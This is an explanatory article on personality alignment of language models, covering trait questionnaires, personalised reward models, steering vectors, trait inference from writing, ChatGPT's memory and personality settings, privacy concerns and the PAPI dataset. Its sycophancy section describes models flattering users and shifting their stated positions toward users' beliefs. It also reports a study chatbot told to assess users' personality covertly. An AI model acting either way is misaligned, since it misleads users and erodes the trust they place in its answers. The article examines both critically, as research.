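# Personality alignment: fitting a language model's responses to an individual's traits

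## What personality alignment means

Personality alignment is the attempt to make a large language model respond in line with one person's traits, values and preferences. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are built on one. Aligning a model means shaping its behaviour, and developers ordinarily align models to standards meant for everybody: a model should be helpful, tell the truth and refuse to assist with serious harm. Personality alignment adds a target that differs from user to user.

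Zhu, Yang and Zhang introduced personality alignment in an August 2024 preprint, *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*. They define it as fitting a model's behaviour to an individual's preferences and priorities, "mirroring their behavior, thinking, and decision-making", and add that responses should "resonate with the user's traits". Zhu, Weng and colleagues presented a later version under the same title at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, which keeps the definition and extends the work from ordinary personality traits to three darker ones.

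One criticism of existing methods is that they treat everyone in a society as having the same values. In customer service, for instance, some people care most about politeness and others want the problem fixed quickly, so a model tuned to the average of the two may suit neither group.

Personality alignment contrasts less sharply with shared standards than it first seems, because helpfulness already depends on who is asking. An explanation of a mortgage that helps an accountant may be useless to a first-time buyer. Honesty, however, requires giving both of them the same answer about whether the mortgage's interest rate is fixed. Fitting a model to a person is therefore compatible with the shared standards when it only changes how the model helps, but conflicts with them when it changes what the model presents as true.

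Zhu and colleagues credit an earlier paper with a similar term. That paper, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), used the term "personalized alignment" and meant something narrower. It defined three dimensions on which people want different answers and gave each two opposite settings, for a total of eight combinations. For expertise, the response could be one an elementary school pupil could follow or one only a doctoral student in the field could. For informativeness, it could be brief or give full background, and for style, it could sound like a witty close friend or be unfriendly. Users declare which combination they want, so they also decide how much to reveal about themselves. These preferences aren't personality in a psychologist's sense, since the same person may want the expert version for chemistry and the schoolchild's version for tax law.

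### Three aims under one name

Researchers use "personality alignment" for at least three different aims, and they switch between them with little warning. The first is imitation, where the model answers as the user would. The second is a congenial character, where the model expresses traits that the user likes in a conversation partner, whether or not the user has them. The third is service, where the model keeps its own character and uses what it has learned about the user to help them better.

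Suppose an anxious, cautious person has held a secure job for eleven years. A smaller company has offered them a more interesting job, and they ask an assistant whether to leave.

An imitating model gives the answer this person would give. That answer focuses on what could go wrong, gives heavy weight to the pension and the familiar colleagues, and probably concludes that they should stay. Evaluators can check it against what the person says or does when left alone. Imitation is useful for tasks such as drafting a letter in someone's voice or making small choices on their behalf. It is an odd way to give advice, because the person asking already has access to their own opinion.

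A congenial character could have almost any personality. This user may find other anxious people exhausting and prefer a calm, dry, slightly blunt companion. The model then discusses the offer in that voice, and it succeeds if the user enjoys talking to it. The voice alone doesn't determine the advice, since a calm, blunt companion could recommend either staying or going.

A model that aims at service treats the anxiety as information about the user. It might ask how many months of expenses they have saved, whether the new employer will put the notice period in writing, and whether the old employer would take them back. It might break the decision into small steps, because a long list of open questions is hard on an anxious reader. It might point out that the user's dread is real but poor evidence about the new company's finances. The model succeeds if the user decides well by their own standards,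 which is much harder to measure than resemblance or enjoyment.

The published definition covers parts of all three. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the benefits of a matched assistant with the example of a conservative person, who may prefer more cautious advice. That could mean that the person would give cautious advice themselves, likes to hear it, or is well served by it. The three may well coincide for a retired person with modest savings and no wish to gamble, but they may not for the anxious employee, and the difference matters most if the employee wants to be rid of the anxiety. Zhu and colleagues score a model by how closely its questionnaire answers match a person's, which tests imitation but not whether the person likes the advice or benefits from it.

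### Traits and questionnaires

Personality psychologists commonly describe people along five dimensions, the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and interest in new ideas. Conscientiousness covers order, diligence and self-control, extraversion covers sociability and energy, and agreeableness covers trust and consideration for others. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, anger or low mood. Each dimension is a scale, and most people fall somewhere in the middle. The employee in the example would presumably score high on neuroticism. Their caution could reflect high conscientiousness, low openness or both, so even all five scores don't determine what they would decide about the job.

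The Dark Triad is a separate set of three traits: Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation of others), narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). In this research the terms refer to differences within the general population, not to clinical diagnoses. The three aims conflict more sharply over these traits than over caution. A model that imitates a manipulative user has to reproduce the manipulation, and Zhu and colleagues warn that such a model might validate it.

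Researchers usually measure both sets with questionnaires. Each item is a statement, such as "trust others", and the respondent rates how accurately it describes them on a five-point scale from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Zhu and colleagues use a short Big Five questionnaire with 120 items, which takes ten to twenty minutes, and a Dark Triad questionnaire with 27 items, nine for each trait.

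Researchers score each answer from 1 for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate" when the item points toward its trait. Trusting others points toward agreeableness, so agreement raises the agreeableness score. When an item points away from its trait, researchers reverse the scale by subtracting the raw score from 6. For example, "Jump into things without thinking" counts against conscientiousness, so a person who marks it "moderately inaccurate" has a raw score of 2 and a reversed score of 4, which places them fairly high on conscientiousness.

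Reverse-scored items guard against people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. On a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, someone who ticks "very accurate" for every item scores 5 on half of them and 1 on the rest, which averages to 3, the midpoint. Without the reversed items, the same careless answers would look like an extreme personality.

### How developers change a model's answers

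The simplest way to alter a model's behaviour is to change its prompt, the text it receives before it responds, which often includes more than the user's question. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for software developers, recommends writing the desired personality into standing instructions, often called the system prompt, which govern tone, level of detail and style across all interactions. Developers can also describe the user there. Prompting does not change the model itself, so a different prompt can produce different behaviour.

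Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and shape its behaviour. Developers continue the training on a smaller collection of chosen examples, which makes responses like those examples more likely.

Training on human feedback is the form of further training that matters most here, because it is where the shared standards largely come from. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until its responses earn high predicted scores. Jang and colleagues write the goal as

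$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} R(x, \pi(x))$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\pi$ is the language model, $\pi(x)$ is its response and $R$ is the reward model's score. The formula has no place for the person asking. If six raters in ten prefer the short answer, the reward model learns to favour short answers, and the four who wanted detail get short ones as well. Jang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by David Silver and others, suggest that the single score may hide a sum of separate rewards, $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$, for being informative, kind and so on. A personalised version puts a weight on each:

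$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Personality alignment weights qualities such as brevity and completeness according to the user, whereas ordinary alignment uses the same weights for everyone. A model can therefore favour brevity for one person and completeness for another, which a single fixed score can't do because the two conflict.

Another method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations are computed anew for every sentence. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as warmth, and shift the activations along it while the model writes. The direction they add is called a steering vector, and using it requires no change to the prompt or the weights. Zhu and colleagues use this approach in their own matching method.

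### Sycophancy, tone and substance

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, describe its usual forms: shifting answers toward what the user already believes, and giving in quickly when the user objects. They cite evidence that adding "I believe" and an opinion to a question can be enough to cause it. Early studies dealt with factual errors, which anyone can check against the right answer. Later studies turned to social sycophancy, which concerns self-image, feelings and personal decisions, where there is no known right answer to check against. The question about the secure job is an example of this later kind.

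Researchers commonly suspect that training on human feedback is a cause of sycophancy. This is plausible, because if the people who compare responses tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. Personalisation could worsen the problem, since a model that has a description of the user can agree with opinions the user hasn't yet voiced.

Kelley and Riedl distinguish two dimensions on which a response can adapt to a user, in order to separate welcome adaptation from harmful adaptation. Affective alignment covers tone, empathy, rapport and emotional validation. Epistemic alignment covers the positions the model takes, including whether it adopts the user's beliefs and whether it keeps its position under pressure. They treat the dimensions as independent, so a response can be warm but firm, or cold but deferential. They think personalisation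 should ideally change only the affective side and leave the model's accuracy unchanged, whatever the user believes.

Suppose the anxious employee writes, "If I leave, I'll be unemployed within a year." A reply that acknowledges how frightening this feels and takes a slower pace is aligned affectively. A reply that accepts unemployment within a year as the likely outcome, without any facts about the company or the user's field, is aligned epistemically. One reply can easily do both, and its sympathy may then make the unfounded forecast more convincing.

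The distinction is useful but not always clear. Kelley and Riedl count hedging and deference as affective. Yet "the risk may perhaps be smaller than it feels" expresses less confidence than "the risk is small", and a reader who already fears the worst may take the softened sentence as partial agreement. Recommendations are hard to classify for a different reason. Whether the employee should leave depends partly on facts, such as the new firm's finances, and partly on how much the employee minds risk. A model can advise a risk-averse person to stay and a bolder person with the same offer to go without being sycophantic toward either, but it is sycophantic if it gives them different estimates of the firm's chances.

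The three aims carry different risks of reinforcing what a user already believes. Imitation moves the model's positions toward the user's by design, because it includes copying the user's opinions. Giving the model a congenial character can, in principle, affect only its tone. To serve the user, the model must be free to disagree, because a user's traits sometimes explain why the user is wrong.

### Personalised assistants in late 2026

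Commercial assistants already adapt to individuals, though mostly without using personality scores. ChatGPT is the largest case, with about 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, according to OpenAI's count in Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a German-language news report. ChatGPT users have several controls, which work at the same time.

The most direct approach is to let the user choose a personality. OpenAI offers a default style and six alternatives called Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The company states that the choice affects how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. If so, it is only affective alignment. OpenAI's sample answers mostly fit this description. When a user worries about an unanswered message, nearly every personality's answer is that an hour of silence means little, though the wording differs. But some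 answers also differ in content. Before a big presentation, the default personality recommends a slow breath and eye contact, while Efficient recommends choosing one core message and repeating it. Asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the default personality answers "technically… maybe" and Candid answers "not really". These examples are hand-picked and prove little about typical behaviour, but they suggest that changing the voice can also change the advice.

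Users can make finer adjustments on top of the personality. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. Custom instructions are free text in which users write what the assistant should know about them and how it should respond.

Memory differs from all of these because much of it accumulates without the user deliberately writing it. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the feature began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, which ChatGPT usually added to only on a strong cue such as "remember that". In April 2025 the company introduced a background process that compiles information about the user from past conversations, and in June 2026 it began to roll out a much more capable version. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected applications such as Gmail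 as possible sources. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system holds about them, but the summary may be incomplete.

OpenAI's examples of memory at work are closest to service. When asked what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography, ChatGPT without memory gives a general shopping checklist. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash models, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes. Memory can also shape ChatGPT's web searches, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a restaurant search, so it can affect which information goes into an answer as well as how the answer sounds.

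The layers can conflict. A saved memory that the user prefers serious, professional replies may mute a playful personality they selected later, so no single setting determines the personality a user gets. It also depends on the developer's plans. TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* reports that OpenAI intends to merge ChatGPT's conversational mode with its task-oriented Work mode in December 2026. The title comes from an early tester's complaint on Reddit, though a handful of annoyed posts can't show how most users will react. Early testers can recover something like the old conversational style by choosing a different model from the menu, but it is unclear whether that option will outlast the trial.

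## How a person's traits are obtained and represented

Fitting a model to a person requires some description of that person. The description could be five trait scores, a list of opinions, a string of numbers that no human can interpret, or a page of notes. All of these leave out most of the person, and they differ in how much control the user has over what is included.

### Questionnaires

Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, use a public questionnaire with 50 items, ten for each Big Five trait. Averaging the ten ratings for each trait gives five numbers between 1 and 5.

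Averaging loses the differences between a person's answers to individual items. The conscientiousness items include "Pay attention to details" and "Shirk my duties", so an accountant who checks every figure but misses deadlines can get the same score as a nurse who never misses a shift but often misplaces her keys. A model given only the score can't distinguish between these two people.

Kao and Volkova's experiment shows that a trait label alone leaves much unspecified. They gave six language models a one-line description, such as low agreeableness, and had each model fill in the questionnaire 100 times. The average scores mostly fell on the intended side of the scale, but answers to individual items often did not. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 1.33 out of 5 when told to have low agreeableness, yet it never agreed that it insults people. Training against hostile language may explain this mismatch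 better than the vagueness of the label does. But mismatches also appeared on harmless items. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, told to have low extraversion, never denied feeling comfortable around people.

Short questionnaires add noise. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, used one with only two items per trait. They report its internal consistency, an estimate of how much of the variation in scores reflects something the items share and how much is noise from single items. A perfect questionnaire would score 1. Theirs scored 0.70 for extraversion but only 0.32 for agreeableness. A standard formula predicts the consistency $\rho_k$ of a questionnaire $k$ times as long, if the added items are as good as the old ones:

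$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Going from two agreeableness items to ten ($k = 5$) would raise reliability from 0.32 to about 0.70. Greater precision therefore takes more of the user's time. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) also attributes weak results elsewhere in this research to short questionnaires.

Longer questionnaires don't solve all the problems with self-report. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) lists the familiar ones: respondents present themselves favourably, they get tired, and their answers don't record how their behaviour changes with the situation. For example, an anxious employee may be calm with clients but very worried about their pension. For personalisation, questionnaires have the clear advantage that respondents know they are describing themselves and can stop. They also produce data that other researchers can reuse, such as the PAPI dataset of real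 people's answers.

### Past opinions

A system can also record a person's opinions on particular issues instead of their traits. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) tested whether these opinions are needed or whether a person's demographic group is enough. It used surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, on 15 topics, each with about 100 questions and 5,340 respondents. The surveys recorded region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income.

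Hwang and colleagues paired up respondents who matched on all of these and measured how often they agreed. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, discounts agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The matched pairs scored around 0.5. If chance would produce agreement on 40% of questions, a pair with a kappa of 0.5 agrees on 70%. People who share all their demographic traits therefore still differ widely in opinion.

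Hwang and colleagues give the example of two Asian women who are both political independents. A survey asked how important it is for gun owners with children at home to keep all their guns unloaded. One woman considered it essential, and the other considered it important but not essential. A model that received only their demographics predicted the same answer for both and was wrong about the first. The model was stereotyping, since it treated each woman as a typical member of her group. When the researchers added some of the women's other opinions, such as how much they blamed video games for gun violence, the model predicted both answers correctly.

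They also argue that political ideology is a poor guide, because around 80% of the pairs who mostly agreed with each other had different ideologies. But only about 16% of all pairs shared an ideology, so most like-minded pairs were bound to differ in ideology. Among like-minded pairs, the share with a common ideology was barely above that 16% on guns, at 19%, but reached 40% on political views. Ideology therefore provided a good deal of information about some topics and very little about others.

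Next they had an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family predict people's answers. For each topic they sampled 100 respondents, put a fifth of each person's answers into the user profile and tested the model on the rest. With no profile, the model picked the exact answer 43% of the time. Adding demographics and ideology raised this to 47%. Using only the eight past opinions most relevant to the question gave 52%, and combining them with demographics and ideology gave 54%. They found the relevant opinions by converting each opinion and the new question into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and taking the nearest ones. Three opinions chosen this way did as well on their own as up to 16 unselected ones with demographics and ideology added.

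The gains were uneven. Adding opinions to demographics and ideology raised accuracy on guns from 51% to 63% but lowered it on automation from 49% to 48%. Hwang and colleagues trace one common error to misleading wording. In their example, a Black Democrat had said that the phrase "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. The model correctly predicted from demographics and ideology that this person supported the Black Lives Matter movement, but it predicted the opposite once it was given the opinion about LGBT rights, apparently because the phrase "does not describe me well" also appeared among the possible answers.

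A newer model might avoid that mistake and score well above 54%, but it would not remove the variation among respondents whose recorded traits are similar. An opinion profile also omits people's reasons and becomes outdated when they change their minds. Because it consists of the user's positions, it gives a model exactly the information required for epistemic alignment, and Hwang and colleagues warn of echo chambers.

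### Choices between answers

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. A user may not realise that they dislike long lists of caveats until they see one answer with the list and one without. Developers already collect people's choices between answers to train reward models, but they usually pool the choices from everyone.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar et al., 2024) uses a person's choices to represent them as a vector, a list of numbers usually written $z$. The vector serves a similar purpose to the user-specific weights described earlier, except that the system learns from data which differences between users matter, and the individual numbers aren't named.

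The method has two main parts. An encoder takes in a handful of comparisons, each consisting of two answers and the user's choice, and outputs an estimate of $z$ with a margin of uncertainty. A reward model then scores any new answer together with $z$, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. The difference between two scores gives the probability that this user prefers answer A to answer B:

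$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A,z) - r(B,z))}}$$

In a simplified case, a user's vector has only two numbers, 1.2 for brevity and −0.4 for reassurance. A brief answer without reassurance scores 1.2, and a long, reassuring one scores −0.4. The difference is 1.6, so the model predicts an 83% chance that this user picks the brief answer. In the real method, a neural network computes the scores, and nobody decides in advance what each number stands for.

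Poddar and colleagues train both parts together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid D)}\big[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $D$ is the user's set of comparisons and $q(z \mid D)$ is the encoder's estimate. The first term rewards vectors that predict the user's choices well. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the encoder for moving away from $p(z)$, a default spread of vectors that stands for what the system assumes before it has any evidence. A new user with two comparisons therefore stays close to the default, with wide uncertainty, and a user with many consistent comparisons moves away from it. The system can also use the uncertainty to decide what to ask next, by choosing a pair of answers that would narrow it most.

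Poddar and colleagues tested the method on language models with simulated users, each of whom followed a fixed rule such as always choosing the more honest answer. Real people contradict themselves and get bored, so their vectors would be harder to learn. The method also can't represent a difference that no one in the training data showed.

Users also can't read the vector, so they can't check it for mistakes and correct them as they could with a list of their opinions. Choices record what appealed to someone at the time. If the anxious employee always picks the more reassuring answer, the vector will encode a preference for reassurance, and the training formula doesn't distinguish a kinder tone from a more optimistic forecast.

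### Ordinary writing

Most people will never fill in a questionnaire for their chatbot, but they write to it regularly. If a model could infer personality from those messages, it could build a profile with no extra effort from the user.

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 adults who had taken a 100-item personality questionnaire through a Facebook application and donated their posts to research. They gave the models each person's 200 most recent status updates, in batches of 20, and asked them to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait without any worked examples (zero-shot). The correlation between inferred and self-reported scores averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. The models reached most of this accuracy with far fewer than 200 updates, and 20 updates contain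 only about 340 words.

A correlation, written $r$, runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when the inferred scores are no help in ranking people and 1 when the two sets of scores line up perfectly. Its practical meaning is clearer from a simpler question: how often would the model place someone on the correct side of the average? If both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions), the answer has an exact formula:

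$$P(\text{correct side}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from geometry. If both scores are measured in standard deviations from their averages, one can treat a person as an arrow pointing in a random direction from the centre of a circle. The inferred score is the arrow's length along one axis, the true score is its length along another, and the angle between the axes is $\arccos r$. The scores have opposite signs only when the arrow falls in one of two wedges of that angle, which happens with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

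At $r = 0.3$, the model is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At $r = 0.5$, it is right 67% of the time. Even if the model places someone two standard deviations above average on neuroticism, at $r = 0.3$ that person still has about a one in four chance of being below average.

The formula also assumes that the developer compares each inferred score with the average inferred score. Both models in Peters and Matz's study rated people too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness and too high on neuroticism. A developer who used the raw scores without this comparison would make more mistakes than the correlation suggests.

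These correlations are low, but users' Facebook friends did only about as well as GPT-4. Peters and Matz had friends' personality ratings for 68 of the users, and these correlated with the users' own ratings at about 0.30 on average. The sample is small and the friends used a ten-item questionnaire, but the result suggests that the task is hard for people too. Peters and Matz also cite earlier software, trained specifically to predict personality from posts, that reached an average of 0.37.

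#### Newer models and richer text

Marengo and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even averaged across both models and both years, the correlations ranged only from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. Their abstract gives higher figures, 0.18 to 0.31, which are corrected for noise in the two-item scales. The correction divides a correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's consistency, so for openness 0.20 becomes 0.20/√0.42, or about 0.31. The corrected figures estimate how well the models would match a noise-free questionnaire, but they depend on a measure of consistency that is unreliable with only two items.

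The two models agreed with each other far more than with the users, and their combined scores correlated at between 0.58 and 0.83. Marengo and colleagues take this as a sign that both pick up the same real signals of personality. But shared stereotypes about what an outgoing person posts would produce the same pattern, so agreement between models is weak evidence that either is right. Developers who check one model's profile against another's could easily become overconfident.

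In conversation, a model can ask questions that reveal a person's traits. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot before completing a 60-item personality questionnaire. Some participants talked to a bot secretly instructed to assess their personality, some to a bot told to get to know them, and the rest to an ordinary helpful assistant. The average correlations between the bot's inferences and the questionnaire scores were 0.44, 0.22 and 0.12, respectively. Only the last condition is close to normal chatbot use, and its predictions were barely better than chance for any individual. However, 15 messages is very little compared with months of stored chats.

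Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used much more text, from interviews with 518 adults that averaged almost 3,000 words. Prompting GPT-5 mini to score the transcripts still gave weak and inconsistent results, even when the prompt told it to reason step by step. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants' transcripts and questionnaire scores and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, it reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. Openness remained hard to predict.

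| Source | People | Text | Model | Correlation | Correct side of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 1,000 | 200 Facebook updates | GPT-4 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Marengo and colleagues | 1,214 | Two years of Facebook posts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 56% |
| Peters and colleagues | 566 across all three bots | 15-message chat, bot assessing personality | GPT-4 | 0.44 | 65% |
| | | 15-message chat, bot getting acquainted | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 57% |
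| | | 15-message chat, ordinary assistant | GPT-4 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues | 518, about 104 of them in the test | Interview | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini | 0.72 (best trait, better run) | 75% |

The last column applies the formula above to each correlation. All the correlations are averages over the five traits except the one for interviews, which is the best single result.

That best result needs some caution because the interviews came from five earlier projects, and the questions differed between projects. The participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. If these groups also differ in personality, a fine-tuned model could score well partly by recognising a firefighter and predicting the typical firefighter's scores. Testing it on a group absent from its training data would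 show how much of its accuracy comes from information about the individual. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also finds that customised models match self-reports better and that zero-shot scoring does worst, which supports the general point that training helps.

Zero-shot scoring can work, though. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models scored people's spoken streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know the subject do in published studies, and averaging the scores from all seven models worked best. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the study covered more than 160 people and did not directly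 compare the models with the participants' own friends and relatives.

The type of text may explain part of this spread. People edit themselves on Facebook, and a request for spreadsheet help reveals little about the person asking, while a diary or a rambling monologue is full of worries and plans. Using a newer model evidently doesn't make up for uninformative text or missing training. However, GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, is a small model, and later ones may do better.

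#### Wrong inferences and stereotypes

Models seem to be poor at estimating how accurate their trait inferences are, so a cautious system may not be able to rely on a model's confidence when deciding which inferred traits to use. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* summarises a study in which Piastra and Catellani had ChatGPT-4 infer Big Five traits from written text. They found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40, and the model's confidence ratings were a poor guide to whether it was right. According to 360info, the texts were more than 2,400 student essays and posts by nearly 300 users of the social network X.

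The errors also differ between groups. In Peters and Matz's sample, women rated themselves as slightly more agreeable than men did. Both GPT models inferred a much larger gap, even though they weren't given anyone's gender. A blunt woman might therefore get a profile that is too agreeable, because her writing resembles other women's in ways unrelated to bluntness. Women also rated themselves as more neurotic than men did, but the models found no significant difference in that trait, so the errors don't simply follow the usual stereotype. Peters and Matz can't say whether the distortion comes from the models' training data or from how men and women present themselves online.

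### Stored memory summaries

Chat assistants with memory usually store written notes about the user instead of trait scores. OpenAI doesn't publish the full procedure behind ChatGPT's memory, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) built their own version for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They recruited 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. A model then read each student's history in pieces of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and extracted details from each piece for a profile of the student. The average history was about 34,000 tokens, or seven pieces.

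The procedure can lose important context. Because the extracting model determines which facts count as lasting, it can record one bad week as a permanent trait. Suppose the anxious employee asks about panic attacks three times in the days before an interview. The summary "user suffers from panic attacks" would omit the interview, the dates and the possibility that the questions were about someone else. Every later conversation would then start from that summary.

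Jain and colleagues also had two models describe each participant's personality and politics from the full chat history, and asked participants to rate the descriptions. By these ratings, GPT-4.1 Mini described politics at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Both models did better on personality. They declined to guess far more often about politics, presumably because students' questions about coursework and recipes reveal little about their political views.

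These ratings can't be compared with the correlations above. People tend to accept vague, pleasant descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone, so a paragraph that calls someone thoughtful and eager to avoid needless conflict may be rated highly even if it contains little information about that person. A stronger test would be to show participants their own description among several written for other people and ask them to pick it out.

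Users can correct a memory summary, which they can't do with a learned vector. But Jain and colleagues found that profiles of this kind made three of the five models they tested more likely to side with the user in personal conflicts.

### The model's implicit picture of its user

A chat model can adapt to a user without a stored profile. As it processes a conversation, its activations begin to encode what the user is probably like, and this information can affect its answers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) showed how to read this information from the activations.

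They worked with a version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and looked for four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. First they collected artificial conversations in which language models played users with known attributes. They ran these conversations through LLaMA-2 and recorded its activations, which form a long list of numbers $h$ at each layer of the model. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the attribute from the activations:

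$$P(\text{attribute} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate, for example, conversations with wealthier and poorer users. The probe then estimates the attribute for conversations outside its training data. Because the probe only computes a weighted sum, it can't derive the attribute through complex computation, so its success means that the activations represent the attribute fairly directly.

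A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, because activations also contain information that never affects the output. To test whether the model uses it, Chen and colleagues shifted the activations along a direction associated with an attribute while the model was writing, much as a steering vector does. The answers changed to suit the new attribute. For example, when they shifted the activations toward higher socioeconomic status, the model recommended more expensive options for the same question. The directions that were best for reading an attribute were not the best for controlling it, so the researchers trained separate probes for control.

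They put both sets into a dashboard beside the chat window. It displays the model's current estimates of the user's attributes, which shift as the conversation goes on, and lets the user override them. Users otherwise can't see these estimates. A user who notices that the assistant has classed them as poorly educated can change the setting and compare the answers.

Language models wrote the example conversations used to train the probes, so the probes learned from a model's imitation of how old or poor people write, which may differ from how they actually write. The probes also detect only attributes that researchers labeled. Chen and colleagues studied demographic attributes. A probe for neuroticism would need conversations from people whose neuroticism had been measured, so researchers would still need questionnaires.

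### Inference without consent

People who fill in a questionnaire choose to reveal information about themselves, but a model can infer their traits from their writing without their choosing to reveal them. Peters and Matz regard this as a threat to privacy and self-determination. The Facebook users in their study agreed between 2007 and 2012 to donate their posts to research, when nobody could have told them what a large language model would infer from status updates.

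A chatbot can also assess people's personality without their noticing. In the experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz, the most accurate bot was told "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". Participants had agreed to join a study and knew they were talking to an AI, but did not know what the study was about. They found this bot about as natural and pleasant as the one that was only getting to know them, and preferred both to the ordinary assistant on these measures. This suggests that a company could ask users questions designed to reveal their personality without putting them off.

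Low accuracy doesn't stop a company from using inferred traits to target users. At $r = 0.3$ a model is often wrong about any given person, but if a company with millions of users picks the tenth with the highest inferred neuroticism, that group will on average be about half a standard deviation more neurotic than the user base as a whole. That difference is large enough to be useful to an advertiser who sells to worried people. The many users whose neuroticism was overestimated get the same treatment, and they usually can't dispute the inference because they don't know it was made.

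Models can also estimate mental health symptoms from what people say. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own symptoms and models' ratings based on only minutes of recorded speech. Ratings by friends, relatives and clinicians usually match people's own about as closely. Such estimates could help a clinic whose patients have agreed to them, but an assistant could draw similar conclusions about a user who was only complaining about their week.

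Peters and Matz point to the European Union's AI Act, which bans social scoring as well as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An assistant that privately estimates its user's neuroticism to choose a gentler tone doesn't clearly fall under either ban. Deleting old chats may not help the user much, because a few new messages could be enough to rebuild the estimate.

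## How a match between model and person is scored

Zhu and colleagues built the PAPI dataset to test whether a model's responses fit a particular person. In their main test, the model receives some of the person's questionnaire answers and predicts the others. Its score is how far those predictions are from the person's actual answers.

### The PAPI dataset

PAPI combines Big Five answers from 307,313 online volunteers with Dark Triad answers from 18,192 online volunteers. The two collections are separate, so researchers can't use PAPI to study how a person's narcissism relates to their agreeableness.

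The Big Five task uses the 300-item IPIP-NEO-300 and a shorter, 120-item version of it, the IPIP-NEO-120, which Johnson (2014) developed. The model receives a person's answers to the short version and predicts their answers to the long one. The Dark Triad task uses a single questionnaire of 27 items. The model receives 18 answers, six for each trait, and predicts the other nine.

Both tasks assume that personality is stable enough for some answers to predict others. A person who makes friends easily will probably also say that they enjoy parties, but some sociable people hate parties. A model given only the fact that someone is extraverted will usually miss such an exception, so a model that predicts it from the person's other answers has learned something about the individual.

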